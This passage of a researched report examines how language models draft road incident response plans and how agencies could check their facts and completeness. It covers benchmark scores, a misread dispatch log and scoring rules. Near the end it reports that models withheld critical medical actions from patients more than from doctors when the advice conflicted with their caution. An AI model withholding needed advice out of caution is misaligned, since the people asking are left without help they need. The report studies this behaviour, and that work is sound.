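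Tests of models on first aid are small. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management*, West, Edwards and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five cases, three times each. The cases were a drowning, an animal bite, an opioid overdose, a lightning strike and frostbite. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-4o scored 1.5 for the accuracy of its first-aid advice and Claude scored 2.0. Both scored between 1.9 and 2.0 for safety but lower for completeness, at 1.3 and 1.5. In these cases, the models were more likely to leave something out than to recommend something dangerous. The study had only 15 answers per model and included no road crash, so it can't show how either model would advise someone at one.

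An older chatbot, Microsoft's Bing, did worse when researchers asked it what to do about a heart attack, for users in the United States, Gambia and India. Two reviews describe what appears to be the same test. According to *Applications of large language models in cardiovascular disease*, the answers covered between 7.3 and 16.8 percent of the guideline content and often failed to mention calling an ambulance or starting CPR on an unresponsive person. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* reports incorrect advice in 5 of 20 answers each for the United States and Gambia, and in 9 of 20 for India.

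The incorrect advice included the wrong emergency number. The correct number depends on the country, and is 911 in the United States and 999 or 112 in Britain. In a separate test, the Bing chatbot guided a bystander who was unsure whether the victim was breathing. In 5 of 10 runs, it never asked for the address. Good instructions on chest compressions would have been little use if no ambulance crew knew where to go. These chatbots are obsolete, and newer ones may avoid such lapses. The test is still a useful model for a road agency because it counts the missing question separately from the bad advice.

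### Breakdowns and failing vehicles

The right advice for a driver depends on what the car is doing at that moment. If the brakes fail on a moving car, the usual advice is to pump the pedal, shift to a lower gear and apply the parking brake gradually. The driver should leave the ignition on, because switching it off can disable the power steering, and taking out the key may lock the steering wheel. Telling the driver to switch off the engine is therefore dangerous when the car is rolling downhill without brakes, but correct when smoke is coming from under the hood and the car has stopped.

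The occupants of the smoking car should then get out and move well away. Britain's Highway Code warns against opening the hood to fight an engine fire, because the extra air makes the fire flare up. A model that treated smoke as a sign of an ordinary breakdown might suggest looking under the hood to find the cause, which is reasonable advice for a car that won't start.

The hardest question is whether to stay in a vehicle that has stopped on a fast road. The Highway Code tells drivers who stop on a British motorway to leave by the left-hand door if they can do so safely, and to wait behind the barrier. Drivers who can't get out safely, for example because the car has stopped in a middle lane, should keep their seat belts and hazard lights on and call 999. So "get out of the car" and "stay in the car" are each correct in some cases and potentially fatal in others. The advice to use the left-hand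 door also applies only in countries that drive on the left. A driver who followed it on the right shoulder of an American freeway would step out into traffic.

Countries can give opposite instructions for the same situation, as they do with warning triangles. German law requires the driver to place one behind the car, about 100 meters back where traffic is fast. Britain's Highway Code forbids using them on motorways because walking along the road to place one is too dangerous. A model that had learned mostly from German sources could tell a driver on a motorway near Birmingham to follow the German rule, which would mean walking about 100 meters along the road.

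A model's scores on chemicals or first aid are a poor guide to how well it advises drivers in these situations. A useful test would use pairs of calls that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether the driver can reach the barrier, and would count each harmful answer separately. A model that always told drivers to get out might be right about most breakdowns on the shoulder but wrong for every driver stuck in a middle lane. An average score would hide this if most of the test calls came from the shoulder.

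### What to copy and what to compose

These four kinds of instructions are risky for the same reasons. They often contain an exact value that someone has to look up, or depend on a condition that reverses the advice. Many also include a step that nobody can undo after noticing the mistake.

| Situation | Exact detail | Condition that reverses the advice | Irreversible step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cargo | UN number and distances | The material reacts with water | Entering the gas without protection |
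| Electric vehicle | Location of the cut loop on that model | The battery is sodium, not lithium-ion | Cutting a high-voltage cable |
| Injured person | Local emergency number | Fire or traffic threatens the person | Moving someone with a spinal injury |
| Failing vehicle | National rule on warning triangles | The driver can't get out safely | Stepping into moving traffic |

It helps to separate looked-up content from composed content. Looked-up content, such as the isolation distance for a chlorine spill, has an approved wording or value that is the same for every incident of its kind. Composed content, such as which ramp the fire engine should use, has to fit one incident. Language models are useful for composing because no manual describes the particular truck and ramp involved. They add little when a plan needs an isolation distance, because any departure from the approved value is likely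 to be a mistake.

A plan should therefore copy the following from an approved source, word for word:

- isolation and protective distances, and the choice of extinguishing agent
- procedures for disabling a particular vehicle, with the manufacturer's diagram
- first-aid instructions for bystanders
- instructions to drivers on whether to get out, where to wait and what to do about fire or failed brakes
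- emergency telephone numbers

The approved text should keep its conditions and exceptions. The model can still write the rest of the plan, including the description of the scene, each crew's tasks and the message to other drivers. If one of those passages needs a distance, a program can insert it from the table.

For hazardous cargo, much of this material is already in a suitable form. *Emergency Response Guidebook 2024*, a page in the public chemical database PubChem, has a table of UN numbers with their guides, names and a note for gases that are toxic to inhale. A program could use this kind of table to find the right guide and print the official page. The agency would have to replace the data with each new edition, and the plan should show which edition it used.

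Copying the instructions does not help if the model chooses the wrong entry. If it reads 1017 as 1018, the program will print the instructions for R-22 instead of those for chlorine. The plan should show the number and the name of the substance together, so that a responder who sees "refrigerant gas" on the screen and "chlorine" on the tank can stop. Someone should confirm the substance, the make and year of a car, or whether a driver can reach the barrier before anyone takes an irreversible step that depends on it.

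The *Emergency Response Guidebook* has a general guide, number 111, for responders to use when they suspect dangerous cargo but can't yet identify it. Vehicle and first-aid instructions need a similar approved fallback for when nobody knows the right entry. Without one, a model that has to fill every field in the plan will probably guess.

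## Checking the facts on which a plan rests

Approved instructions help only if the facts used to choose them are right. The first check therefore compares every factual statement in the plan with the incident record, which consists of the dispatch log, the operator's notes and the camera images. It covers the location, direction of travel, blocked lanes, vehicles, injuries, cargo and units already sent. The check can show that the plan fits the incident that happened, but not that the response is a good one.

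### A tow truck that became an address

In their 2025 study, Grigorev and colleagues print the log of a real crash, California incident 21455531, with plans that two models wrote from it. The log comes from the California Highway Patrol's dispatch system and is full of abbreviations and number codes. One entry mentions a blanket or an animal in the second or third lane, and another lists a white Honda and a silver sedan. A later entry describes a single vehicle that ran into trees and is blocking a southbound lane, and ends with "1185 EXP."

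Gemini Flash 1.5 treated those last words as an address. Its plan is for an accident at "1185 Expressway," and it says "1125 RDWY," from another entry, is probably a nearby reference point. GPT-4o's plan leaves the exact location unspecified and interprets 1185 as a request for a tow truck.

The California Highway Patrol's *Aural Brevity Card* (2021), a list of radio codes, supports GPT-4o's reading. Code 11-85 means a tow truck and 11-25 a traffic hazard, so "1125 RDWY" is a hazard in the roadway, presumably the blanket or animal. "EXP" is not on the card but probably stands for "expedite." The next numbered entry gives the name and telephone number of Sebastopol Tow, and the one after that, "REQ ETA FOR 1185," is a request for the tow truck's estimated time of arrival, which fits "expedite" but not "expressway."

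GPT-4o's plan has factual errors too, and they are harder to spot.

| Log entry | Likely meaning | GPT-4o's plan | Gemini's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1185 EXP" | Tow truck, urgent | Tow request | Address of the crash |
| "1125 RDWY" | Hazard in the roadway | Code not mentioned | Nearby reference point |
| "1039 SEBASTOPOL TOW" | Message delivered to the tow company | Tow truck on its way | Tow company contacted |
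| "WHI HOND SED VS SIL SED," later "SOLO VEH" | Two cars, later one | Two cars, and a vehicle in the trees | One car |
| "BLOCKING SB LANE" | One southbound lane | The southbound lane | Southbound lanes |

Code 10-39 means that someone delivered a message or item, so the log shows only that the dispatcher had reached the tow company. An operator who read in GPT-4o's plan that the truck was on its way might stop following up on it. Neither plan mentions the conflict over the number of cars. The silver sedan may have driven off, the first caller may have been mistaken, or the log may mix two incidents. Somebody needs to find out, because a missing second car could have an injured person in it.

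Gemini's plan also gives most of the work to "E1," which it describes as a fire engine still on its way. But the entry that begins with "E1" comes just after a line showing a unit at the scene. The log contains three assignments and three clearances, so every unit may have left by the end. The status lines in the printed log don't name the units, so we can't tell which, if any, were still there.

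### Looking up the place

A check against the road map would have caught "1185 Expressway." A program searches the map for each place name in the plan, within the area that the control room covers. "1185 Expressway" has a number and a type of road but no road name, so a strict search should find no match. The program then marks the location as unconfirmed, and the operator sees the warning before sending anyone. The search has to be strict because map services often return the nearest match when they can't find an exact one. A lenient search could find number 1185 on the wrong expressway and appear to confirm the mistake.

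The program should also compare numbers in the log with the code list. The list includes 1185 and 1125, but either could be a house number in another log, so the program should show the operator both readings.

A map search can confirm only that a place exists. If the plan had put the crash on Highway 116, which runs through Sebastopol, the search would have found the road even though it isn't in the log. The correct location was probably in the original record, because Grigorev and colleagues explain that records of this kind include location details, but the prompt they print contains only the free text. An ordinary program could have copied the location from the record into the plan.

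Matching an address to a map is fairly accurate, but not accurate enough to show the direction of travel. *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft* (2026) compared matched addresses in Los Angeles police records with stored coordinates. Numbered addresses matched through the US Census Bureau's service were a median of 12 meters from the stored coordinates, and 94 percent were within 100 meters. On a freeway, 12 meters can separate the northbound lanes from the southbound ones, so the direction needs to be confirmed separately. The study could not validate matches for intersections, which callers often use to describe where a crash happened.

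Public maps are even less reliable about lanes. In *PAVE* (2026), a study of road network modeling, OpenStreetMap had lane tags for 29 of the 44 approaches to the test intersections, and the tags gave the correct layout for only 13 of those 29. Freeway data may be better, but a control room should still check lane numbers against its own road inventory or a camera.

### From a log to a list of facts

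The check is easier if the system extracts the facts before the model writes the plan. An ordinary program can first replace the codes with their meanings. In *Application and Evaluation of Large Language Models for Forecasting the Impact*, Jagadeesh, Iyer and colleagues (2025) did this for 2,777 crashes in the San Francisco Bay Area, using a highway patrol glossary. GPT-4o mini then extracted details such as the number of vehicles and blocked lanes.

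The meanings of radio codes must come from the list used by the agency that wrote the log. *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (2026), which analyzes Baltimore police radio, gives 10-23 as the code for arriving at the scene. On the California card, 10-23 means "stand by." If a model used the Baltimore meaning to interpret a California log, its plan could count a waiting unit as already at the crash.

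Next, the model puts the facts into fixed fields. *SentinelAI* (Ho and Zaslavsky, 2026) describes a system that does this with an American standard for emergency incident data, which has separate components for the event, the responding units, people and vehicles, calls and locations. Templates list the fields required for each type of incident, and subject experts can edit these templates without changing the program. A missing road name is easier to notice as an empty required field than in a paragraph of fluent prose.

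Each value should link to the log entry it came from. Grigorev and colleagues prompted a model to give accident descriptions only as exact quotes from the log. A program can test whether a quote occurs there, and a quote with an invented exit number would fail. But an exact quote can still be misunderstood. They also told the model to leave out response actions, yet the accident description it extracted includes "1185 EXP," which is a request for a tow truck. The operator therefore needs to see the original words next to the interpretation.

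For incident 21455531, the result might look like this:

| Field | Value | Log entry | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road and place | Blank | None | Unknown, ask now |
| Direction | Southbound | 9 | Confirm by camera |
| Lanes blocked | One, number not given | 9 | Incomplete |
| Vehicles | One or two | 4 and 9 | Conflict |
| Injuries | None | 19 | Changed from unknown |
| Cargo | Blank | None | Unknown |
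| Hazard in the road | Blanket or animal | 1 and 5 | Unresolved |
| Tow truck | Requested | 9, 10 and 14 | Arrival not confirmed |
| Units at the scene | Unclear | Status lines | Ask dispatch |

A plan must not treat missing information as a "no." The log has no entry about cargo, but that may only mean that nobody checked. People as well as models can also treat uncertain facts as certain. The researchers' own reference answer for this incident includes a request for animal control with the note "Animal in the road," although, based on the log, it could have been a blanket.

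The program and the operator then compare the fields with sources outside the log. They check the location against the map, the lanes and vehicles against camera images if a camera shows them, and the units' positions against dispatch data. For network monitoring, Li and colleagues recommend checking that sources match in place and time and are up to date. The same checks make sense here, because a camera image from before the crash would show a clear road. Agreement between two sources is weak evidence if both repeat what the same caller said.

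Someone has to ask for any facts that are still missing. *Auto311* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an automated system for non-emergency calls, does this during the call. It is designed to ask again when it is unsure of an answer and to hand the call to a person after three attempts. In the California case, someone would ask the unit at the scene which road it was on and near which exit. Asking for the number of cars could wait a minute longer, since a crew can set off without knowing it but not without a destination.

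### Correct format, wrong lane

Fixed fields create a risk of their own, because a completed form looks reliable. The system that turns highway images into standardized warnings is a good example. Tong, Solmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent AI Framework for Road Situation Detection and C-ITS Message Generation*, tested it with two Gemini models on 103 images from Chinese highways:

| Result | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
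|---|---|---|
| Correct message format | 100% | 100% |
| Correct cause of the hazard | 77.67% | 70.87% |
| Correct number of lanes | 56.31% | 62.14% |
| Correct status of each lane | 47.57% | 44.66% |

Both models detected every real hazard but also raised false alarms. The newer model did worse on most measures and took more than four times as long. Today's models may well read lanes better, but they would also produce correctly formatted messages, so the format still wouldn't show which messages were wrong.

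The paper contains an example of this. The prompt defines 0 as an open lane and 1 as a closed one, but the description of the evaluation reverses them. This may be only a writing error, or it may have lowered the lane scores. In a live system, such a mix-up would send drivers into the closed lane, and a format check would not catch it because a string of zeros and ones is valid either way.

Some checks of a plan's content are nearly as easy to run as a format check. For example, a program can reject a plan that closes lane 4 of a three-lane road, provided the program has the right lane count.

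### When a plan lapses

The last entry in the California log changes the incident from 11-83, a crash with unknown injuries, to 11-82, a crash with no injuries. A plan written before that entry might reasonably include an ambulance as a precaution, while a later plan might not. Both could be correct when written, so one of the facts to check is when the plan was written.

A plan should show the time of the latest log entry that the model used. The time the model wrote the plan is less useful, because a plan written a minute ago can rest on a report from half an hour ago. The original California records have a time for every entry, but the text that Grigorev and colleagues gave the models had none, and entry 5 came before entry 4. The models could not tell whether the tow truck was five minutes or an hour late. They also received the complete log, including the final change to "no injuries,"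 so their plans don't show what they would have recommended when the first unit set off. Jagadeesh and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the entries logged before the moment of prediction.

Ho and Zaslavsky's system stores each update as a separate record with its own time. It takes the current status from the newest record and keeps the older ones for review. This works well when the highway patrol officially changes the injury code, but badly when a driver calls at 8:40 to report what he saw at 8:15, because the system then treats outdated information as current. Each record should therefore include when someone saw the scene as well as when they reported it.

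The system can also attach an update to the wrong incident. It links a new report to an existing incident if the two are close enough in time, place and wording, and by default it measures distance in a straight line. Two crashes on opposite sides of a freeway could easily pass that test, and "no injuries" from one might then replace "unknown injuries" for the other. Ho and Zaslavsky don't report how often the links were correct.

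A simple rule is that a plan lapses when one of its main facts changes or when a set time passes without confirmation. The time limit could be ten minutes for a lane closure and longer for a detour, depending on how quickly conditions change on that road. A lapse should not stop work that crews have already begun. The system would mark the instructions that depend on the old fact and prompt the operator to confirm or replace them.

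A plan should be revised faster when the situation gets worse than when it improves. If injuries appear in the log, the plan should lapse at once. A report of no injuries should not cancel an ambulance automatically, because people in shock may not notice that they are hurt, and 11-82 could be a one-digit error for 11-81, a crash with minor injuries. Gemini's plan sensibly had the crew check everyone in the car despite the new code.

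### How often systems get the facts right

When a report arrives by voice, speech-to-text software can introduce errors before a language model receives the text. *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* tested ready-made speech-to-text systems on the Baltimore recordings. The best, Whisper, had a word error rate of 0.482, or about 48 wrong, missing or added words for every 100 spoken. It also tended to miss "10," "4" and "9," which are parts of common radio codes.

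Speech-to-text systems often get addresses wrong even when the speech is clear. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 systems on 300 recordings of workplace dictation. The median system recovered 55.0 percent of the postal addresses exactly and the best recovered 77.5 percent, although the test had only 40 addresses. The system with the fewest word errors overall ranked twelfth at recovering exact values, so a control room that chose its software by word error rate could pick one that is poor at addresses.

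Small error rates also add up across a crash report, which can easily contain about five values. The best system recovered 91.8 percent of all the values in the test but got every value right in only 68.7 percent of the recordings, which contained about five values each.

Chen and colleagues used 11,796 real calls from Nashville's non-emergency line, where minor crashes and road hazards are common subjects. *Auto311* scored 0.90 for the location of the incident, and 0.96 when it used its confidence measure to decide whether an answer was good enough. Across all fields, it scored 0.93 on archived calls and 0.86 on newer ones, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.66 and 0.63 respectively. *Auto311* found every minor crash that was blocking traffic, but one in nine of those it reported as blocking traffic was not.

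The location score of 0.96 measures how similar the system's answers are to the correct ones in keywords and meaning, not the share of locations it got right. An address with one wrong digit could still score well. The confidence measure can also be high for a wrong answer, because it is based on whether the system gives the same answer in repeated runs, and a system can make the same mistake every time.

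Evidence on written records is thinner. Jagadeesh and colleagues inspected a sample of their extracted facts and judged them to have "human-level correctness," but gave no figure. Wang, Kovaceva and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Domain-Adapted Pre-trained Language Models for Implicit Information Extraction in Crash Narratives* that models can extract facts stated outright but do worse when they have to infer something, such as the type of crash for each vehicle. Small models trained on crash reports did better than GPT-4o, and their output revealed some wrong labels in the official data. Investigators wrote those reports after the event, in ordinary sentences, so facts are likely to be harder to extract from a live log full of codes.

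None of these studies measured how often a language model gets the location right from the log of a crash still in progress. An agency could measure this on its own closed incidents by giving the model only the entries available five minutes after the first call and comparing the location in the plan with where crews found the crash. It would count plans that put the crash on the wrong side of the freeway separately from those that were 100 meters off.

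## Completeness: finding what a plan leaves out

A plan can have its facts right and still leave out an action, so a checker has to compare it with a second list of actions. In tests on past incidents, that list is a reference plan. During a live incident, no reference plan exists yet, so the operator has to rely on a checklist the agency wrote beforehand.

### From a plan to a list of ones and zeros

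Similar wording is a poor guide to completeness, because a plan can match the reference almost word for word and lack only the sentence about the ambulance. Researchers therefore reduce each plan to a fixed list of actions, with a 1 for every action it includes and a 0 for every action it leaves out. For the crash on the northbound freeway, with an injured driver and no leak, a list of five actions could look like this:

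| Action | Reference plan | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an ambulance | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Send a tow truck | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Close the right lane | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warn drivers on message signs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Send a hazardous materials team | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Hamming distance between two lists of equal length is the number of places where they differ. In symbols, d = Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the entries for action i in the two lists. Every difference from the reference is either a missed action or an unnecessary one, so the distance is the number of missed actions plus the number of unnecessary ones. Plan A leaves out the ambulance, and Plan B leaves out the message signs. Both also add an unnecessary hazardous materials team, so each has a distance of 2.

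A missed action and an unnecessary one can't cancel out here, unlike in the 2024 study's weighted totals. But a plan that fails to send an ambulance to an injured driver scores the same as one that fails to switch on the signs. The list also can't record details such as how many ambulances to send or where they should go.

### The Incident Response Benchmark

In their 2025 study, Grigorev and colleagues used this method to build the Incident Response Benchmark. They first went through about 1,000 California incident logs and listed 21 actions, ranging from common ones, such as requesting a tow truck or closing a lane, to rare ones, such as calling out a phlebotomist to take blood samples. They then picked 200 logs at random from February 2023.

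To make the reference plans, the researchers gave a language model each log and the list, and told it to mark the actions it found in the log. Some actions were explicit, such as a request for a tow truck. Others were inferred, such as a lane closure from "BLOCKING SB LANE". The researchers then combined the model's marks with their own reading of the logs. They call the result the manual or expert solution, although a model did part of the work.

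Six models from 2024 filled in the same list for each incident. The counts below are totals for all 200 incidents:

| Model | Average Hamming distance | Unnecessary actions | Missed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 2.96 | 237 | 356 |
| GPT-4o | 2.98 | 225 | 372 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.52 | 403 | 302 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.99 | 745 | 253 |
| o1-mini | 6.68 | 1,180 | 157 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.39 | 1,547 | 132 |

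Grigorev and colleagues conclude that Grok 2 and GPT-4o came closest to the experts. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed the fewest actions but added nearly eight unnecessary ones per incident, which the researchers call over-triggering.

All the models occasionally returned a list of the wrong length, in one case with six actions and in another with 32. Sometimes they wrote a Python script to produce the list instead of writing it out, or mixed their reasoning into it. A program can catch these faults by counting the entries and checking their names, and then ask the model again. It should not fill in missing actions with zeros, because the fifteen actions missing from a list of six would then look like decisions not to act.

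### How an empty plan scores

The average incident needed 3.87 actions. The study doesn't state this total, but it reports that a panel of four models found an average of 2.06 of the reference actions per incident (true positives) and missed 1.81 (false negatives). Across all 200 incidents, that makes 774 needed actions.

A plan with no actions at all would miss those 3.87 and add nothing unnecessary, so its distance would be 3.87. That is better than GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and only 0.35 worse than Gemini 1.5 Flash. The empty plan does so well because most entries in the reference are zeros, and a plan gets credit for every action it rightly leaves out, such as sending a phlebotomist to a stalled car.

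The distance also doesn't show how many needed actions the leading models omitted. GPT-4o missed 372 of the 774, so its recall, the share of needed actions it found, was about 52 percent. Recall was 54 percent for Grok 2, 61 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 67 percent for GPT-4o mini, 80 percent for o1-mini and 83 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The order reverses for precision, the share of a plan's actions that are in the reference, which was about 64 percent for GPT-4o and 29 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

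These percentages are approximate because the published figures are inconsistent. The panel's averages also include 0.79 unnecessary actions and 17.35 actions rightly left out, and all four averages add up to 22, not 21. The study's similarity percentages also fit a list of 22. The study does not explain the extra entry.

Recall is just as misleading on its own. *DispatchRAG* (2026) tested systems that decide from a video clip of a traffic accident whether to send an ambulance. Of the 500 clips, 320 showed an accident that needed one. Some systems reached a recall of up to 0.99, but only by sending an ambulance for almost every clip. Sending one every time would give perfect recall and 180 unnecessary trips. A test therefore has to report both missed and unnecessary actions.

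### Why a vote doesn't fill the gaps

One possible remedy is to ask several models and keep the actions most of them choose. Grigorev and colleagues tried every combination of their models, and a panel of four did best, with a distance of 2.60. Compared with GPT-4o alone, the panel cut unnecessary actions from 1.13 to 0.79 per incident. Missed actions hardly changed, falling from 1.86 to 1.81.

The voting rule accounts for part of this. An action needed more than half the votes, which meant three votes in a panel of four and both votes in a panel of two. Panels with an even number of members had a stricter rule than those with one member more or fewer, which probably explains why they had fewer unnecessary actions. A strict rule removes unusual suggestions, but it also removes correct actions that only one or two models suggested.

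The other cause is that the models made many of the same mistakes. GPT-4o and Grok 2 gave the same answer for 89.9 percent of the entries, so they differed on about 2.2 of the 22 entries per incident. They averaged 2.98 and 2.96 errors per incident. Two models differ on a yes-or-no question only when exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of shared errors is (2.98 + 2.96 − 2.2) ÷ 2, or about 1.9 per incident. That is nearly two thirds of each model's errors. If the errors had been scattered at random over the list, the two would have shared only about 0.4 per incident.

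A vote among models can leave out a needed action if some of them rarely choose it. The reference includes "Evacuate or Secure" for 92 incidents, but Gemini 1.5 Flash chose it only twice and Grok 2 never did. In a panel of four that included both, the action could have won a majority for at most two incidents, whatever the other two members chose.

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance, and the more accurate models had more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least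 one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the right answer was often outvoted.

Voting among models also has a hard limit, as Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, no vote can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. In his test, all 67 models failed on the same 17 problems in one set of 330 mathematics problems. He concludes that any gain comes from models that fail on different questions, and that simply adding more models does little.

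An agency could use a lower threshold for the actions that matter most, for example by asking the operator to consider an ambulance if even one model out of four proposes it, while keeping the majority rule for cones and signs. It could also have a second model review the first one's draft, since a reviewer can add an action that no draft contained. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested this on medical advice. Reviews by a model from a different company improved the result by 2.6 percentage points more than a model's review of its own work. The gains depended on a strong model doing the final review, and some teams of models did worse than a single good model.

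### Weighting errors by the harm they do

Grigorev and colleagues gave every action the same weight to keep the method simple and avoid subjective judgments about importance. But equal weights are also a judgment about importance, because omitting an ambulance then lowers a plan's score no more than omitting a phlebotomist.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule that would fix both this problem and that of the empty plan. It tests how well models analyze military planning documents. Experts listed the requirements for each scenario and gave each requirement a weight of 9, 5 or 2, depending on how badly the analysis would suffer without it. They also listed specific wrong moves, each with a penalty of 5 or 9 points. The score is the weight of the requirements met, minus the penalties for wrong moves, divided by the total weight of all the requirements.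 A perfect answer scores 1 and an empty one scores 0.

For the freeway crash, an agency might give the ambulance 9 points, the lane closure and the tow truck 5 each, and the message signs 2, with a penalty of 5 for an unneeded hazardous materials team. Both plans include that team, and they have the same Hamming distance. Plan A, which leaves out the ambulance, would score 7 out of 21, or 0.33. Plan B, which leaves out the signs, would score 14 out of 21, or 0.67.

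Weights also change the best choice when the facts are uncertain. If p is the chance that an incident needs an ambulance, leaving the ambulance out adds p to the plain distance on average, and including it adds 1 − p. A plan therefore scores better on average without the ambulance when p is below 50 percent. If a missed action counts w times as much as an unnecessary one, this threshold falls to 1/(1 + w). With a weight of 9, the plan should include the ambulance when p exceeds 10 percent.

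Applying such weights to the benchmark's published totals changes the ranking completely. The table shows the average penalty per incident when a missed action counts the same as an unnecessary one, five times as much, or ten times as much:

| Plan | Equal weight | Missed × 5 | Missed × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 3.0 | 10.1 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.0 | 10.4 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.5 | 9.6 | 17.1 |
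| GPT-4o mini | 5.0 | 10.1 | 16.4 |
| o1-mini | 6.7 | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.4 | 11.0 | 14.3 |
| Empty plan | 3.9 | 19.4 | 38.7 |

When a missed action counts ten times as much as an unnecessary one, o1-mini leads and the two original leaders are the worst of the six models. The empty plan comes last once a missed action counts about two and a half times as much. A single weight for all missed actions is still crude, but the table shows how much the choice of the best model depends on how much harm an agency thinks a wasted trip does. A wasted trip will do more harm in a rural county with one ambulance than in a city with ten free.

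Published weights don't establish how much worse one harm is than another. Wu and colleagues count mild, moderate and severe medical harm in the ratio 1:8:24, but they chose these numbers because the ranking of models stayed stable when the numbers were changed slightly, not because a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

Any weighted total also lets a plan make up for a serious omission with many small successes. On the MA-Bench scale, five minor items outweigh one critical item. An agency should therefore count missed life-saving actions separately and set a limit on them that applies whatever the other results. Examples include sending an ambulance for an injured person, sending a fire crew for someone trapped, and evacuating people from toxic gas.

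Showing that a model stays within such a limit takes many incidents. If a model misses no ambulance in n incidents that needed one, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. With 40 injury crashes, that upper limit is roughly 7 percent. Even if all 200 incidents in the benchmark had needed an ambulance, a perfect result could not have ruled out a miss rate of 1.5 percent. A test set should therefore contain far more serious crashes than a random sample would.

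### Checklists that depend on the incident

A single list for every incident gives credit for obvious omissions and has no room for special needs. A conditional checklist avoids both problems by linking each required action to a fact in the incident record. For road incidents, part of it might look like this:

| If the record shows | The plan must include | If nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is hurt | An ambulance | Send one anyway |
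| Someone is trapped | A fire crew with cutting equipment | Ask the caller at once |
| A load is leaking | The substance, its guide and a cordon | Keep everyone upwind and away |
| A vehicle can't move | A tow truck of the right class | Ask for the type of vehicle |
| A lane is blocked | A warning ahead of the queue | Check a camera |
| An electric car has crashed | A battery warning to fire and tow crews | Ask for the make and model |

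An empty plan would fail this check for any incident that blocks a lane. The checklist also works during a live incident because it needs no reference plan. A program can quickly check the plan against the rules and show the operator which required actions are missing.

The items have to be precise. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues require each one to cover a single point and have a yes-or-no answer that a reader can find in the plan. Two actions in the Incident Response Benchmark would fail this rule. "Dispatch Police or EMS" gets a 1 even if the plan sends only the police, and "Evacuate or Secure" could mean anything from clearing a street to guarding a wreck.

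A short list is easier to use under pressure. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a benchmark of medical advice, lists only six to eight critical actions for each scenario and grades each as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. "Partial hit" would fit a plan that requests a tow truck but doesn't give the class of vehicle. The benchmark also scores harm from omissions and harm from bad advice on separate scales, and gives the highest weight to emergencies in which minutes matter.

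The program can still overlook three kinds of omission. If the log wrongly lists "no injuries," the rule requiring an ambulance never applies. If the checklist leaves out an action nobody thought of, such as finding a vet for the horses in an overturned trailer, the program won't flag its absence. And a plan can mention every required action but leave one of them unassigned.

A checklist can also encourage padding. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed their limit of 3,000 words, the correlation between score and answer length rose from 0.26 to 0.70. In a control room, a long plan that mentions everything would pass the checklist even if staff had to read to the second page to find the instruction to send an ambulance. Reviewers therefore still need to count unnecessary actions separately.

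### Omissions by newer models

The six models in the Incident Response Benchmark are now old. The closest evidence on newer models comes from other kinds of planning and advice, and suggests that omission is still the main weakness. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested twenty models from 2026, and the best, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Plain omissions accounted for 60 percent of the failed requirements, and incorrect or unsupported statements for less than 2 percent.

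The models met 58 percent of the requirements whose answer was in a single document, 49 percent of those that required combining several facts, and 33 percent of those that required inferring something no document stated. A road plan would probably include a tow truck that an officer has already requested. A separate detour for trucks is easier to miss, because the need for it is clear only from combining two facts, such as a lane closure and a low bridge on the usual diversion.

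A model that takes few wrong actions isn't necessarily thorough. GPT-6 Astra took the fewest in the test but ranked fifth for coverage.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in medicine when they tested 20 language models and four specialized clinical tools. Depending on the system, between 2.9 and 24.6 percent of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80 percent of these errors were omissions. The researchers also scored a plan to do nothing, which carried a risk of severe harm in 37 percent of cases, a higher rate than any system's. A road benchmark should include the same baseline to check whether its measures reward inaction.

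What a model leaves out can also depend on who is asking. Gringras gave models the same medical problems, written once as a patient and once as a doctor. Where the necessary advice conflicted with the models' caution, the share of critical actions they covered was about 13 percentage points lower for the patient than for the doctor. He chose the cases to provoke this conflict, so the gap will be smaller in ordinary use. Still, an agency that tests a model only with questions from operators could overlook omissions in its advice to stranded drivers.

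The most closely related road study covers plans for work zones in Wisconsin. *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans* compared the measures in official plans with those chosen by six small open models that had been further trained on past plans. For incident management, the models found 48 to 65 percent of the official measures, and 47 to 56 percent of the measures they proposed were in the official plan. Engineers prepare these plans over days or weeks, so the results are weak evidence of how complete a model's plan for a live crash would be.

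Military analysis and specialist medicine are also harder than planning for a routine breakdown, and current models may do much better on the California logs. Anyone can test this, because Grigorev and colleagues have published the incidents and the models' answers. But newer models may have seen this data in training, so an agency would learn more by testing them on its own unpublished logs.

### When the log is the reference

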